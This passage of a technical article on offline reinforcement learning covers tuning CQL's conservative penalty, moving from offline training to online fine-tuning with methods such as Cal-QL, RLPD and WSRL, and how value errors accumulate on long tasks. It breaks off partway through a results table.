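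CQL was the first of these methods to make real progress in the larger AntMaze tasks, but its success rates in the large mazes were only 15.8% and 14.9%. It did worse on three of the four hand tasks with the "cloned" datasets, which combine human demonstrations with data from a policy trained to imitate them. It scored 2.1 with a hammer, 0.4 at opening a door and −0.1 at moving a ball. On the fourth, twirling a pen, it scored 39.2, while plain behavior cloning scored 56.9. Kumar and colleagues report scores 2 to 9 times those of the next best offline method on the hand tasks, but many of these scores are below 10, where a large ratio means little.

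### What the penalty costs

A choice between two actions shows how the penalty suppresses good but rare actions. Suppose the episode ends after one step, the data contain the better action with probability $p$, and it pays $g$ more than the other. The policy that maximises CQL's penalised return takes the better action with probability

$$\pi = p + \frac{g\,p\,(1-p)}{2\alpha}$$

capped at 1. With $p = 0.1$ and $g = 3$:

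| $\alpha$ | How often the policy takes the better action |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 10 | 11.4% |

The behaviour policy took the better action 10% of the time, so at $\alpha = 10$ CQL nearly imitates the behaviour policy. At $\alpha = 1$, the better action's reward would have to be 20 higher before the learned policy always took it. If the behaviour policy had taken that action 1% of the time, the reward would have to be 200 higher.

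The penalty depends on the action's share of the data but not on the number of records. An action with 100,000 successful records out of a million gets the same penalty as one with a single successful record out of ten, although we know far more about the first. Kumar and colleagues sketch a version that divides the penalty by the number of records, so it shrinks as data accumulates, but they don't use it in their main experiments.

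Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the rarity of expert data affects CQL on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They built datasets of a million transitions each, mixing random and expert play, and raised the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's scores fell as the random share rose. Even the dataset with 90% random transitions had 100,000 expert ones, so having too few expert transitions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

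Their remedy groups similar transitions into clusters and samples the small clusters more often. It also multiplies the push up by $1 + \delta(s)$, where $\delta(s)$ is the smaller of $D(s)$ and a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, the average adjustment in the first example would be −0.78 instead of −1.78. When Q-values are stored in a table, though, the stronger push adds the same amount to every action's value in a state, so it can't change which action looks best there. It reduces the pessimism that passes back to earlier states, but any help for a rare action within a state has to come from the resampling. Zhang and colleagues report better or competitive scores on most D4RL robot tasks and on their own mixed datasets.

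How much $\alpha$ matters also depends on the domain. *Unified Off-Policy Learning to Rank* (2023) used CQL to learn to rank search results from logged clicks and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 50. Performance barely changed until $\alpha$ was large enough to keep the policy close to the logging policy. CQL with the best $\alpha$ still outperformed plain SAC, so the penalty helped.

### Tuning the penalty without running the policy

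Anyone with only logged data has to choose $\alpha$ without seeing how the resulting policy scores. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this using only the training curves, mainly that of the average Q-value of the recorded actions.

When CQL works, this average rises as rewards spread backward and then levels off. If training continues too long on too little data, the critic gives very low values to everything except the recorded actions. The policy moves towards copying them, and the average starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues call this overfitting. In underfitting, the opposite problem, the penalty or TD error stays high.

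| What to log | Too little conservatism | Too much conservatism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Q-value of recorded actions | Doesn't fall, and may grow without limit | Rises, then falls |
| Penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ | Near or above 0 | Very negative |
| The policy | Prefers actions missing from the data | Comes close to copying the data |
| First remedy | A larger network | Dropout or another limit on the critic's capacity |
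| If that fails | Raise $\alpha$ | Lower $\alpha$ |

Network size comes before $\alpha$ because a small network can produce the same signs as a weak penalty. The full procedure is:

1. Start at $\alpha = 1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the common range, which assumes rewards of ordinary size.
2. Log the average Q-value, the penalty and the TD error separately. Their sum can fall while one of them gets worse.
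3. If the penalty or TD error is high, train a larger network. If the penalty still doesn't fall, raise $\alpha$ until it ends training below 0.
4. If the average Q-value rises and then falls, regularise the critic. If it still falls, lower $\alpha$.
5. If the fall remains, use the checkpoint from the peak, or the next one if the actor learns more slowly than the critic.

Whether a TD error is high can be judged by multiplying it by the length of the task and comparing the result with the range of possible returns. In one simulated task with 30 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, TD errors of 1 to 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, although the returns of two policies could differ by at most 30. The test in step 3 needs care with discrete actions, because the log-sum-exp is never below the largest Q-value, so the penalty can't be negative. In that case, a better measure is the average Q-value of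 the policy's actions minus that of the recorded actions.

Kumar and colleagues checked these signs by varying $\alpha$ on simulated robot-arm tasks:

| $\alpha$ | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Values diverged upwards |
| 0.01 | Values were stable, but the penalty stayed near 0 and the policy was poor |
| 0.1 and 2 | The average Q-value peaked, and the checkpoint at the peak did well |
| 10 | Regularising the critic no longer helped |
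| 50 | Every checkpoint was poor and close to imitation |

Kumar and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real Sawyer robot arm, with 100 demonstrations for each of two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer. Standard CQL failed all 12 trials of each task. The curves suggested underfitting, so they increased the policy network from 3 to 9 convolutional layers. The arm then succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

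A WidowX arm learned to pick up and place an object from 200 attempts by a noisy script, about a third of them successful. During training, the average Q-value rose and then fell. The checkpoint just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and later ones succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With the critic's capacity limited, three of the four checkpoints tested succeeded 7 or 8 times. Nine trials are too few to distinguish 7 successes from 4 with any confidence, but the steady decline is what we would expect from the fall in the average Q-value.

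This procedure doesn't work for BCQ, BEAR or TD3+BC, because their critics don't include the penalty and so don't produce the same curves. It did work for BRAC once Kumar and colleagues added BRAC's own penalty to the Q-value.

The 2020 paper also offers an automatic version, which adjusts $\alpha$ during training. The user sets a budget $\tau$ for the bracket in the log-sum-exp formula. $\alpha$ rises when the bracket exceeds $\tau$ and shrinks towards 0 when the bracket is below it. On the medium AntMaze with diverse data, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with $\alpha = 5$. But $\tau$ needs tuning too. At $\tau = 2$, $\alpha$ sometimes reached the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus a million. At $\tau = 10$, the Q-values in some runs on human demonstrations diverged above a million, while $\tau = 5$ kept them stable. Kumar and colleagues chose $\tau$ from the predicted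 Q-values alone, so someone with only logged data could do the same.

### Reproductions

Later work has confirmed Fujimoto and Gu's finding that CQL's scores depend heavily on details outside the penalty. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) raised CQL's total score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 698.5 to 731.9 by sampling 50 actions per state instead of 10, replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones, and cutting the actor's learning rate from 3e-4 to 1e-4. The 2020 CQL paper had recommended an even lower rate, 3e-5, which its theory of slow policy changes supports.

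The way researchers report scores adds to the uncertainty. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) presents a library of single-file implementations of offline algorithms, benchmarked on D4RL. Its maintainers, corl-team, list both the final and the best score of each run, and warn that the two differ significantly and that papers don't always make clear which one they report. The difference is especially relevant to CQL because its policy can get worse late in training.

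*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms more fairly by giving each one a fixed range of hyperparameters for all nine datasets and simulating tuning with a limited number of test episodes. No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall, with ReBRAC ranking first on five datasets at some tuning budget and IQL on four. Jackson and colleagues then built a single program that can reproduce most of the earlier algorithms by changing its settings, but they left out CQL because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

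CQL's complexity makes it slower to run, since it evaluates the critic on many sampled actions for every recorded one. In Jackson and colleagues' fast code, a million updates took 9.8 minutes for CQL, 6.8 for ReBRAC, 4.0 for IQL and 3.1 for TD3+BC. In an older library, CQL took 204 minutes and IQL 80.

They also found that a few test episodes can mislead. On Hopper's medium data, some policies had a worse average than others but a better best episode. Early in the simulated tuning, the procedure became more likely to choose one of these policies as it ran more tests. Choosing a value of $\alpha$ from one or two test runs carries the same risk.

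### Refinements and current use

Most refinements try to apply the penalty more selectively. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) uses a generative model of the data to separate unseen actions from those the data support, and lowers the values of the unseen ones. It still needs a moderate $\alpha$. Its scores dropped when $\alpha$ was 0. They also dropped when $\alpha$ was large, because the model sometimes misclassified supported actions as unsupported and the algorithm lowered their values too. Calibrated CQL instead sets a floor under the values, mainly to help an agent that will later collect its own data.

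*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPQL, which combines CQL's penalty with the kind of multi-step target that PQN uses. This target includes longer stretches of recorded reward, so it depends less on the estimated values of the learned policy's own actions, and the penalty has less overestimation to correct. On Walker2d, CQL's score changed considerably with $\alpha$, while CPQL did well even when $\alpha$ was small. A small $\alpha$ also avoids lowering values too far in states that are rare in the data, as CQL tends to do.

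CQL is still taught in textbooks and used in applied work, though it is no longer among the strongest baselines. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) used it in healthcare, where trying out an untrained agent was not an option. Its data came from a random policy, a policy that retrieved a fixed number of items, and a hand-written heuristic. These covered only a small part of the possible states, the situation the penalty was designed for. The study tried $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, all at or below the bottom of the textbook's range.

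A strong penalty also hurts performance if the agent later starts to collect its own data. In the CPQL experiments, the performance of agents trained with CQL dropped when they switched to ordinary SAC and began to collect new data, and the drop was larger when $\alpha$ had been larger.

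## Moving from a fixed dataset back to exploration

An agent trained on a fixed dataset can often improve by acting in its environment and learning from the results, a stage called online fine-tuning. This lets it test actions it has misjudged. Staying close to the data made offline training safe, but it limits improvement during fine-tuning because the policy seldom tries better actions. Many agents also get much worse before they improve, and some never recover.

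### Why performance drops at the start

One cause is that conservative training leaves the values too low. Suppose a recorded action truly returns 0.8, but CQL's penalty has pushed its estimate down to 0.2. While exploring, the agent tries another action, which returns 0.4. That action looks twice as good as the recorded one, so the policy switches to it and the return halves. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern on a task where a robot arm places a ball in a bowl. CQL's average Q-value jumped when fine-tuning began, and the policy recovered its old success rate only as the values rose to their true range.

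Another cause is the change in the data. Suppose the critic correctly values an action at 0.8, but the action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state where, after offline training, the critic values the policy's next action at only 0.1. With no reward on this step, the target is about 0.1, so the update lowers the good action's value towards 0.1. The lower value then enters the targets of earlier states. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this a "downward spiral" in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. Old transitions in the batch counteract it by raising the value again.

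To measure how much the old data help, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on a simulated kitchen task with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% old data in each batch. With less old data, the TD error on the old dataset grew substantially, while the error on new data stayed small. Measuring TD error only on the training batches would therefore not reveal the problem. With no old data, the performance of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. IQL doesn't penalize unseen actions, so the failure isn't specific to methods that do.

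A temporary drop in score is less serious. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it over 24 runs of its own method, HiP3. The median run took 12,000 steps to return to its starting score, and the slowest took 38,000. On a robot that acts ten times a second, 12,000 steps are 20 minutes of worse behaviour. Recovery can take much longer, as in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), where IQL's score on Hopper dropped sharply and took up to a million steps to finish above its starting point.

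### Cal-QL: a floor under the penalty

Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. It stops the penalty's downward push on an action once the estimate falls below the value $V^\mu(s)$ of a reference policy $\mu$, normally the behaviour policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

When $Q(s,a)$ is below $V^\mu(s)$, $\max(Q(s,a), V^\mu(s))$ is constant with respect to $Q$, so its gradient is zero and the downward push on $Q(s,a)$ stops. The algorithm can use the return that followed each state in its recorded episode as $V^\mu(s)$. If the data lack complete returns, a network can estimate $V^\mu(s)$ instead, and using one made little difference in the kitchen tasks.

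If the reference value in the earlier example is 0.5, the penalty no longer pushes the recorded action's estimate below 0.5, so the new action at 0.4 doesn't replace it. An action that returns 0.6 would still replace it, even though the recorded action returns 0.8. This lower limit protects the policy only from actions worse than the reference policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off by splitting the gap between the best possible return and the current policy's return into two parts:

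$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \underbrace{V^*(s) - \max_a Q(s,a)}_{\text{values too low}} + \underbrace{\max_a Q(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)}_{\text{values too high}}$$

The floor limits the first part, and conservatism limits the second. The floor helps most when the reference policy is already good, because $V^*-V^\mu$ is then small.

They compared methods on 11 tasks with simulated robots, including mazes, a kitchen and a five-fingered hand. The scores below are out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible score during fine-tuning, from 0 (none) to 1 (worst):

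| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with the old data, no offline training | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| SAC alone | – | 4 | 0.96 |

Removing the penalty abruptly was worse than keeping it, even though agents that lost it still trained on the old data. In the medium-sized mazes, though, switching to SAC worked as well as Cal-QL, while in the kitchen tasks the score fell almost to zero.

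Cal-QL matters most when the data are narrow. In a maze where every recording went from the same start to the same goal, CQL's score dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With varied recordings of a maze of the same size, the two methods performed similarly, and Cal-QL's floor was almost never active. The share of transitions where the floor is active is therefore worth logging.

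Cal-QL's advantage doesn't hold everywhere. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* inserted offline training into an online run, and fine-tuning with Cal-QL performed worse than the IQL-based version in every environment.

### RLPD: no offline training

Ball and colleagues' method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), avoids the transition altogether. The agent starts with random weights and learns online from the beginning, with the old data as extra training material:

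1. Put the old data in one buffer and the agent's own transitions in another.
2. Draw half of each batch from each buffer.
3. Train as in REDQ, with ten critics and several gradient steps per environment step, but add layer normalisation and use either one or two critics in each target.

RLPD draws half of each training batch from the old dataset and half from new experience, so new data isn't a tiny share of the batch even when the old dataset is large. If the agent instead added 10,000 new transitions to a buffer of a million old ones and sampled uniformly, only about 1% of each batch would be new. Ball and colleagues found that starting with a buffer of mediocre data in this way helped at first but limited later improvement. The exact proportion of old to new data mattered little, but training on old data alone failed, so RLPD isn't an offline method.

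Across 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, most of which trained offline first. It usually caught up with them within about 10,000 steps. It scored 2.5 times the best earlier result on a door-opening task and solved all six AntMaze tasks in less than a third of the usual number of steps. In a harder test, Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations from a dataset of 500 recordings. RLPD still beat earlier work, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task.

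Using the lower of two critics' estimates in the target hurt performance in the largest maze. For a new task, Ball and colleagues suggest first testing whether to use the lower estimate, then whether to include SAC's bonus for random actions, and then the depth of the network.

RLPD starts without a competent policy, so its first episodes are poor. This does no harm in simulation, but it may rule the method out on a machine that is already doing useful work.

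### Warm-up phases and discarding the old data

Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep the starting policy without keeping the dataset, which can be large, private or slow to train on. Their method, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), has three stages:

1. Train a policy and a critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Freeze the policy and let it act for 5,000 steps, storing the results in an empty buffer.
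3. Discard the old dataset and train with SAC, without any penalty, using ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step.

The warm-up supplies transitions from states the policy visits, so the critic can adjust to them before the policy changes much. Without it, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs. Replacing the warm-up data with 5,000 old transitions also gave worse results, which supports the explanation that the change in data causes the collapse.

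WSRL clearly beat other methods that discard the data, and it usually matched or beat methods that keep it, including RLPD. Using Cal-QL instead of SAC after the warm-up made learning much slower, so removing the penalty helped here, although it had hurt in the earlier comparison. WSRL's warm-up, normalisation and ensemble probably explain the difference, because they keep the values stable without the penalty.

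*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds an intermediate phase, of 25,000 environment steps, between offline and online learning.

The offline critic may not be worth keeping. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, started from a policy trained by imitation and compared a pretrained critic with a randomly initialised one on six robot-arm tasks. Pretraining helped little and sometimes hurt, and any early lead disappeared. They attribute this to the pretrained critic learning the values of the imitation policy, when fine-tuning needs the values of a better policy. Maximising values offline didn't fix this mismatch.

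Training several policies on the same data, letting each one act, and starting the critic on the pooled results improved fine-tuning performance by 26% on average over ordinary critic pretraining. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also skips the offline critic, then briefly trains a new critic on the old data before fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues found that the offline critic sped up learning in AntMaze, where the datasets cover many routes. Dong and colleagues instead used expert data, which contain few alternatives to compare. A pretrained critic is therefore more likely to help when the data are varied.

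The policy can also lose what it learned. Many offline methods include an imitation term, and once the old data are gone, that term trains the policy to copy its own recent behaviour. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied this problem in flow policies, which can represent several ways of doing a task. They froze the imitation model after offline training and let the critic keep learning. After a million online steps, the success rate on a two-cube task was 85% with the frozen model and 40% with continued imitation. On a ball-dribbling task, the rates were 71% and 19%.

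Weakening the imitation term to a tenth of its usual strength didn't prevent the collapse. A warm-up of 25,000 steps did, but freezing still gave better results. But the remedy depends on the flexible model. When Islam and colleagues replaced it with a simple Gaussian policy, performance collapsed. ReBRAC, which has a simple actor, failed with or without its imitation term.

### Robots: from QT-Opt to fine-tuning in minutes

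*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) showed early on how much a little new experience can add. Seven robot arms learned to pick objects from a bin using a camera image, with a reward of 1 for lifting an object and a small penalty for each step. QT-Opt has no conservative penalty, but it uses the lower of two target networks' estimates, and its last layer keeps every Q-value between 0 and 1, so the estimates can't grow without limit.

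The team collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, about 800 robot-hours. The first came from a scripted policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time. Once the learned policy reached 50%, it took over, with a random action one time in five. They then tested each version on objects that were not in the training data:

| Training data | Successful grasps |
| --- | --- |
| 320,000 logged attempts | 78% |
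| 580,000 logged attempts | 87% |
| 580,000 logged attempts and about 28,000 new ones | 96% |

The new attempts cut the failure rate from 13% to 4%, an improvement of as many percentage points as 260,000 extra logged attempts gave. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that new attempts expose the policy's current mistakes, especially grasps that it wrongly predicts will work. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the fine-tuned version also trained for longer.

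They raised the new data's share of each batch from 1% to 50% over the first million updates, so that the network would not overfit to the first few attempts. They also fixed the number of updates per new transition at between 6 and 11, so that training would not run ahead of data collection when a robot broke down.

A simulated experiment shows why the logs alone worked so well. A scripted policy and a partly trained policy each succeeded about 30% of the time. QT-Opt reached 20% success when trained on 300,000 transitions from the scripted policy and 37% on the same number from the partly trained one. With 150,000 from each, it reached 86%. The scripted policy nearly always moved down and then up, so its data contained few alternative actions at each point. The partly trained policy made more varied mistakes.

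Later systems need far less robot time because they start from a capable policy. Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on a robot arm that inserts a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. *SERL* (2024), a robot-learning package built on RLPD, had the same old data but started from a random policy, and it didn't succeed once after 50 minutes. This comparison covers only one task.

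The newest work fine-tunes vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports highly reliable performance across a range of manipulation tasks after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, though a person had to reset the scene after each attempt.

*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (September 2026) started from a model fine-tuned on only ten demonstrations per task, which succeeded at most 15% of the time on each of the four tasks. Within 30 minutes, its method, RAPolicy, reached 100% on plugging in a charger and stayed there. It finished at 98% on picking up a banana, 70% on wiping a whiteboard and 60% on stacking blocks. EXPO-FT finished at 72% on the banana task, well below what its developers describe, perhaps because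 the starting model was weaker or because it wasn't tuned for this comparison.

### When to keep, weaken or remove conservatism

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple test. Run the offline policy for some episodes and compare its average return with the average return in the dataset. Then preserve whichever is better:

| Offline policy compared with the data | What to preserve | Settings where this clearly won |
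| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly better | The policy, with a warm-up or the offline penalty, and no old data | 24 of 32 |
| Clearly worse | The data, as half of each batch, perhaps with new networks | 19 of 23 |

In the other eight settings the two were about equal, and most differences between the methods were small. The rule was right in 45 of 63 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in 3. It explains why WSRL beats RLPD in a large AntMaze but does much worse than RLPD at moving a ball with a robot hand. On the ball task, Cal-QL scored only 3 out of 100 before fine-tuning, so there was little to preserve.

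Returns worked much better for this test than the critic's estimates. When Li and colleagues classified the settings by Q-values instead, the rule was right only 51% of the time and gave the opposite of the correct answer 30% of the time. But average return ignores coverage, so it can undervalue a varied dataset with low returns.

Keeping the offline penalty was usually a mistake, even when the policy was better than the data. The penalty reduced the early drop in performance but also limited later gains. The warm-up did better in 27 of 32 settings, and the penalty did better only when the policy was already close to optimal. The penalty also makes sense if an early drop would be dangerous or expensive.

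Once fine-tuning starts, four patterns in the logs suggest what to change. Two of them need a sample of old data for measurement, even if the agent no longer trains on it:

| Pattern | Likely problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning, Q-values are far below the returns the policy earns | Too much conservatism | Retrain offline with Cal-QL's floor |
| Q-values on new data fall soon after the start, and the score follows | Downward spiral | Return to the offline policy, collect a longer warm-up and remove the penalty |
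| TD error grows on old data but stays small on new data | The critic is losing what it learned | Put old data back in the batches if the score also falls |
| Q-values rise above the largest possible return | Too little protection against overestimation | Add layer normalisation and more critics before restoring the penalty |

The third pattern has to be read alongside the score because some forgetting is harmless. In a representative case where the policy was better than the data, Li and colleagues saw the error on old data peak near 100 without the values diverging. Where the policy was worse than the data, the error passed 1,000 in the first 100,000 steps and the values diverged. Keeping a copy of the offline policy to fall back on is also sensible, as *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* recommends.

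### Directed exploration after offline training

Removing the penalty lets the agent explore but doesn't direct its exploration. A common approach is to add an optimism bonus and choose the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \beta\,U(s,a)$, where $U$ measures uncertainty, for instance by how much several critics disagree. *A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task, because the scales of $Q$ and $U$ differ between tasks. The bonus can also widen the gap between old and new data, which is already a cause of the early drop.

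Nakamoto and colleagues' comparison included O3F, a method that explores optimistically during fine-tuning. Its average score barely changed, from 44 to 45, but its score rose from about 90 to 98 in the two medium mazes and fell from 68 to 1 in one of the large mazes. Cal-QL, with no special exploration, did better overall.

McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2023), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that novelty rewards made training less stable by changing the reward the agent was learning, and that agents using optimism bonuses looked only a short way ahead. Their algorithm, PTGOOD, plans several steps ahead to reach regions that the behaviour policy rarely visited but where fairly high rewards are expected, and it leaves the reward unchanged.

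An agent can also stray too far from the states in its old data. *ANCHOR* (2026) measures this with Random Network Distillation, the novelty measure that NGU uses, by counting how many new states are more unusual than 95% of a sample of the old ones. On a kitchen task, keeping the policy close to the frozen offline one coincided with fewer unusual states and a smaller early failure. The measurements don't show whether the unusual states or the failure came first.

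In *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023), an optimistic policy explores during fine-tuning, and a separate policy then trains with pessimism on all the data collected. This raised the average performance of several fine-tuning methods by 14% to 26%. The method requires storing the data and running another round of training, but exploration can be bolder because the exploring policy is never deployed.

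## Long tasks: errors that accumulate over many backups

The remedies in the earlier sections keep value estimates from growing without limit and from favouring actions that the data don't contain, but the estimates can still be too inaccurate to guide an agent through a long task. A one-step target relies on the estimate for the next state, which in turn relied on the estimate for the state after it. A 1,000-step task therefore links up to 1,000 estimates, and each link can add a small error.

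### How a small bias adds up

Suppose every target is too high by a small amount $\varepsilon$, for instance because of the maximum over noisy estimates. The estimate one backup from the end is then wrong by $\varepsilon$, the one before it by $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon$, and so on. After $H$ backups the error is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

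The table gives this total as a multiple of $\varepsilon$:

| Steps to the end, $H$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | No discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 982 | 4,000 |

Suppose a robot is 1,000 steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.999$. The true value of its state is about −632. A bias of 0.01 per backup raises the estimate by 6.3, or 1%, which seems harmless. But one wasted step lowers the true value by only 0.37. If all routes had the same bias, the ranking of actions would not change. If the bias is 0.010 along a route with one wasted step and 0.009 along the direct route, it raises the estimate for the longer route by 0.63 more, which is enough to make that route look better.

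A lower discount factor limits the total bias but doesn't solve the problem, because it also shrinks the penalty for wasting a step far from the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same bias adds at most 1, but a wasted step 1,000 steps from the goal lowers the return by only 0.00004. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park suggests that accumulated bias is the main reason practitioners almost never use a discount factor above 0.999.

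To add up to 6.3 in the robot example, the errors also need to have the same sign. If each backup added 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total would typically be about 0.2 in size. The maximum in Q-learning's target tends to select overestimates, so the errors tend to be positive.

### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect in a task called the combination lock, which has $H$ states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the last state. The researchers chose the correct actions at random, so the network has to memorise all of them.

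They trained DQN on fixed data that covered the lock evenly, so neither poor exploration nor missing actions could explain a failure. One version used one-step targets and the other 64-step targets. With 4,096 states, the value of the goal has to pass through about 4,096 backups to reach the start with one-step targets, but only about 64 with 64-step targets.

As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the other version's. Both versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, which the researchers could calculate exactly. The error also grew with distance from the end, so the estimates were least accurate near the start. That is also where the agent has to detect the smallest differences in value, because a mistake in the first state wastes one step, while a mistake near the end wastes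 thousands.

Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped one-step DQN little or not at all, while 64-step DQN did well with the default network. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step DQN might succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, but they claim that the resources needed to make it work grow too quickly with the length of the task.

### Why a low TD error proves little

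The lock's similar TD errors are less surprising once we write the TD error in terms of the errors in the values. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the estimate minus the true value for a fixed target policy. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, start from the identity

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

where the Bellman error is the TD error averaged over the environment's randomness (with the sign reversed). The errors on the two sides of a backup largely cancel if they have the same sign. If every estimate is 100 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bellman error is $100 - 99 = 1$. If the estimates are instead wrong by +1 or −1 at random, and these errors average out over the next states, the Bellman error also has a size of 1. The two runs would look the same in the log, although the first has value errors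 100 times as large.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a discount of 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100, even when the average covers all the states that the target policy visits. If data is missing, the value error has no upper limit. Suppose every reward is 0 and the dataset contains only a move from $s_0$ to $s_1$. If the estimates are 99 for $s_0$ and 100 for $s_1$, the target for $s_0$ is $0.99 \times 100 = 99$ and the TD error is 0, but both true values are 0.

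They also tested this on standard benchmarks by training value functions for fixed policies in three ways. With a million on-policy transitions, the residual-gradient method had the lowest Bellman error, ordinary learning from frozen targets came next, and regression on observed returns had the highest. The errors relative to the true values didn't follow this order. With off-policy data, directly minimising the Bellman error could bring that error close to zero while the values remained badly wrong.

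So the TD error measures how closely the network fits its own targets, and a low one doesn't show that the value function is good. On long tasks, a better test is the earlier comparison of predictions with observed returns, split by distance from the end of the episode. If the prediction error grows with this distance, that suggests errors are accumulating over backups. If the agent can't act, recorded episodes from a deterministic task can still reveal values that are too low, but not values that are too high. If a recording reaches the goal in 300 steps, an estimate that implies a shortest route of 400 steps must be wrong, but one that implies 200 may be right.

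### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues designed the lock to explain the results of a larger experiment that tested whether more data and larger networks were enough to solve long tasks. They used four of the hardest goal-reaching tasks in OGBench: steering a humanoid through a giant maze, solving button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm. Scripts generated up to a billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, by wandering the maze, pressing random buttons or moving random cubes.

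The experiments avoided other sources of difficulty where possible. The agents received exact positions instead of images, and the tests left out goals that would require generalising beyond the data. Existing methods learned well from the same kind of data with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that coverage wasn't the problem.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and their scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. The methods were cloning with a flow policy, IQL, SAC+BC (SAC with an imitation term) and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from random ones and doesn't bootstrap.

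Increasing the SAC+BC networks to up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the default size, raised some scores but left the tasks unsolved, and each of the largest runs took eight days. Using ten critics instead of two, flow policies and different learning rates made little difference overall. Weight decay, larger batches and five times as much training each helped in the maze but not much on the other three tasks. Slow learning therefore probably contributed to the failure in the maze, but it doesn't explain the rest of the failures.

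### What n-step returns and SHARSA changed

Replacing the one-step target in SAC+BC with an n-step return, and changing nothing else, improved both the scaling and the final scores on many tasks. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, later compared a wide range of methods on the same tasks with a billion transitions each. These are some of their success rates, in percent:

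| Method | Humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
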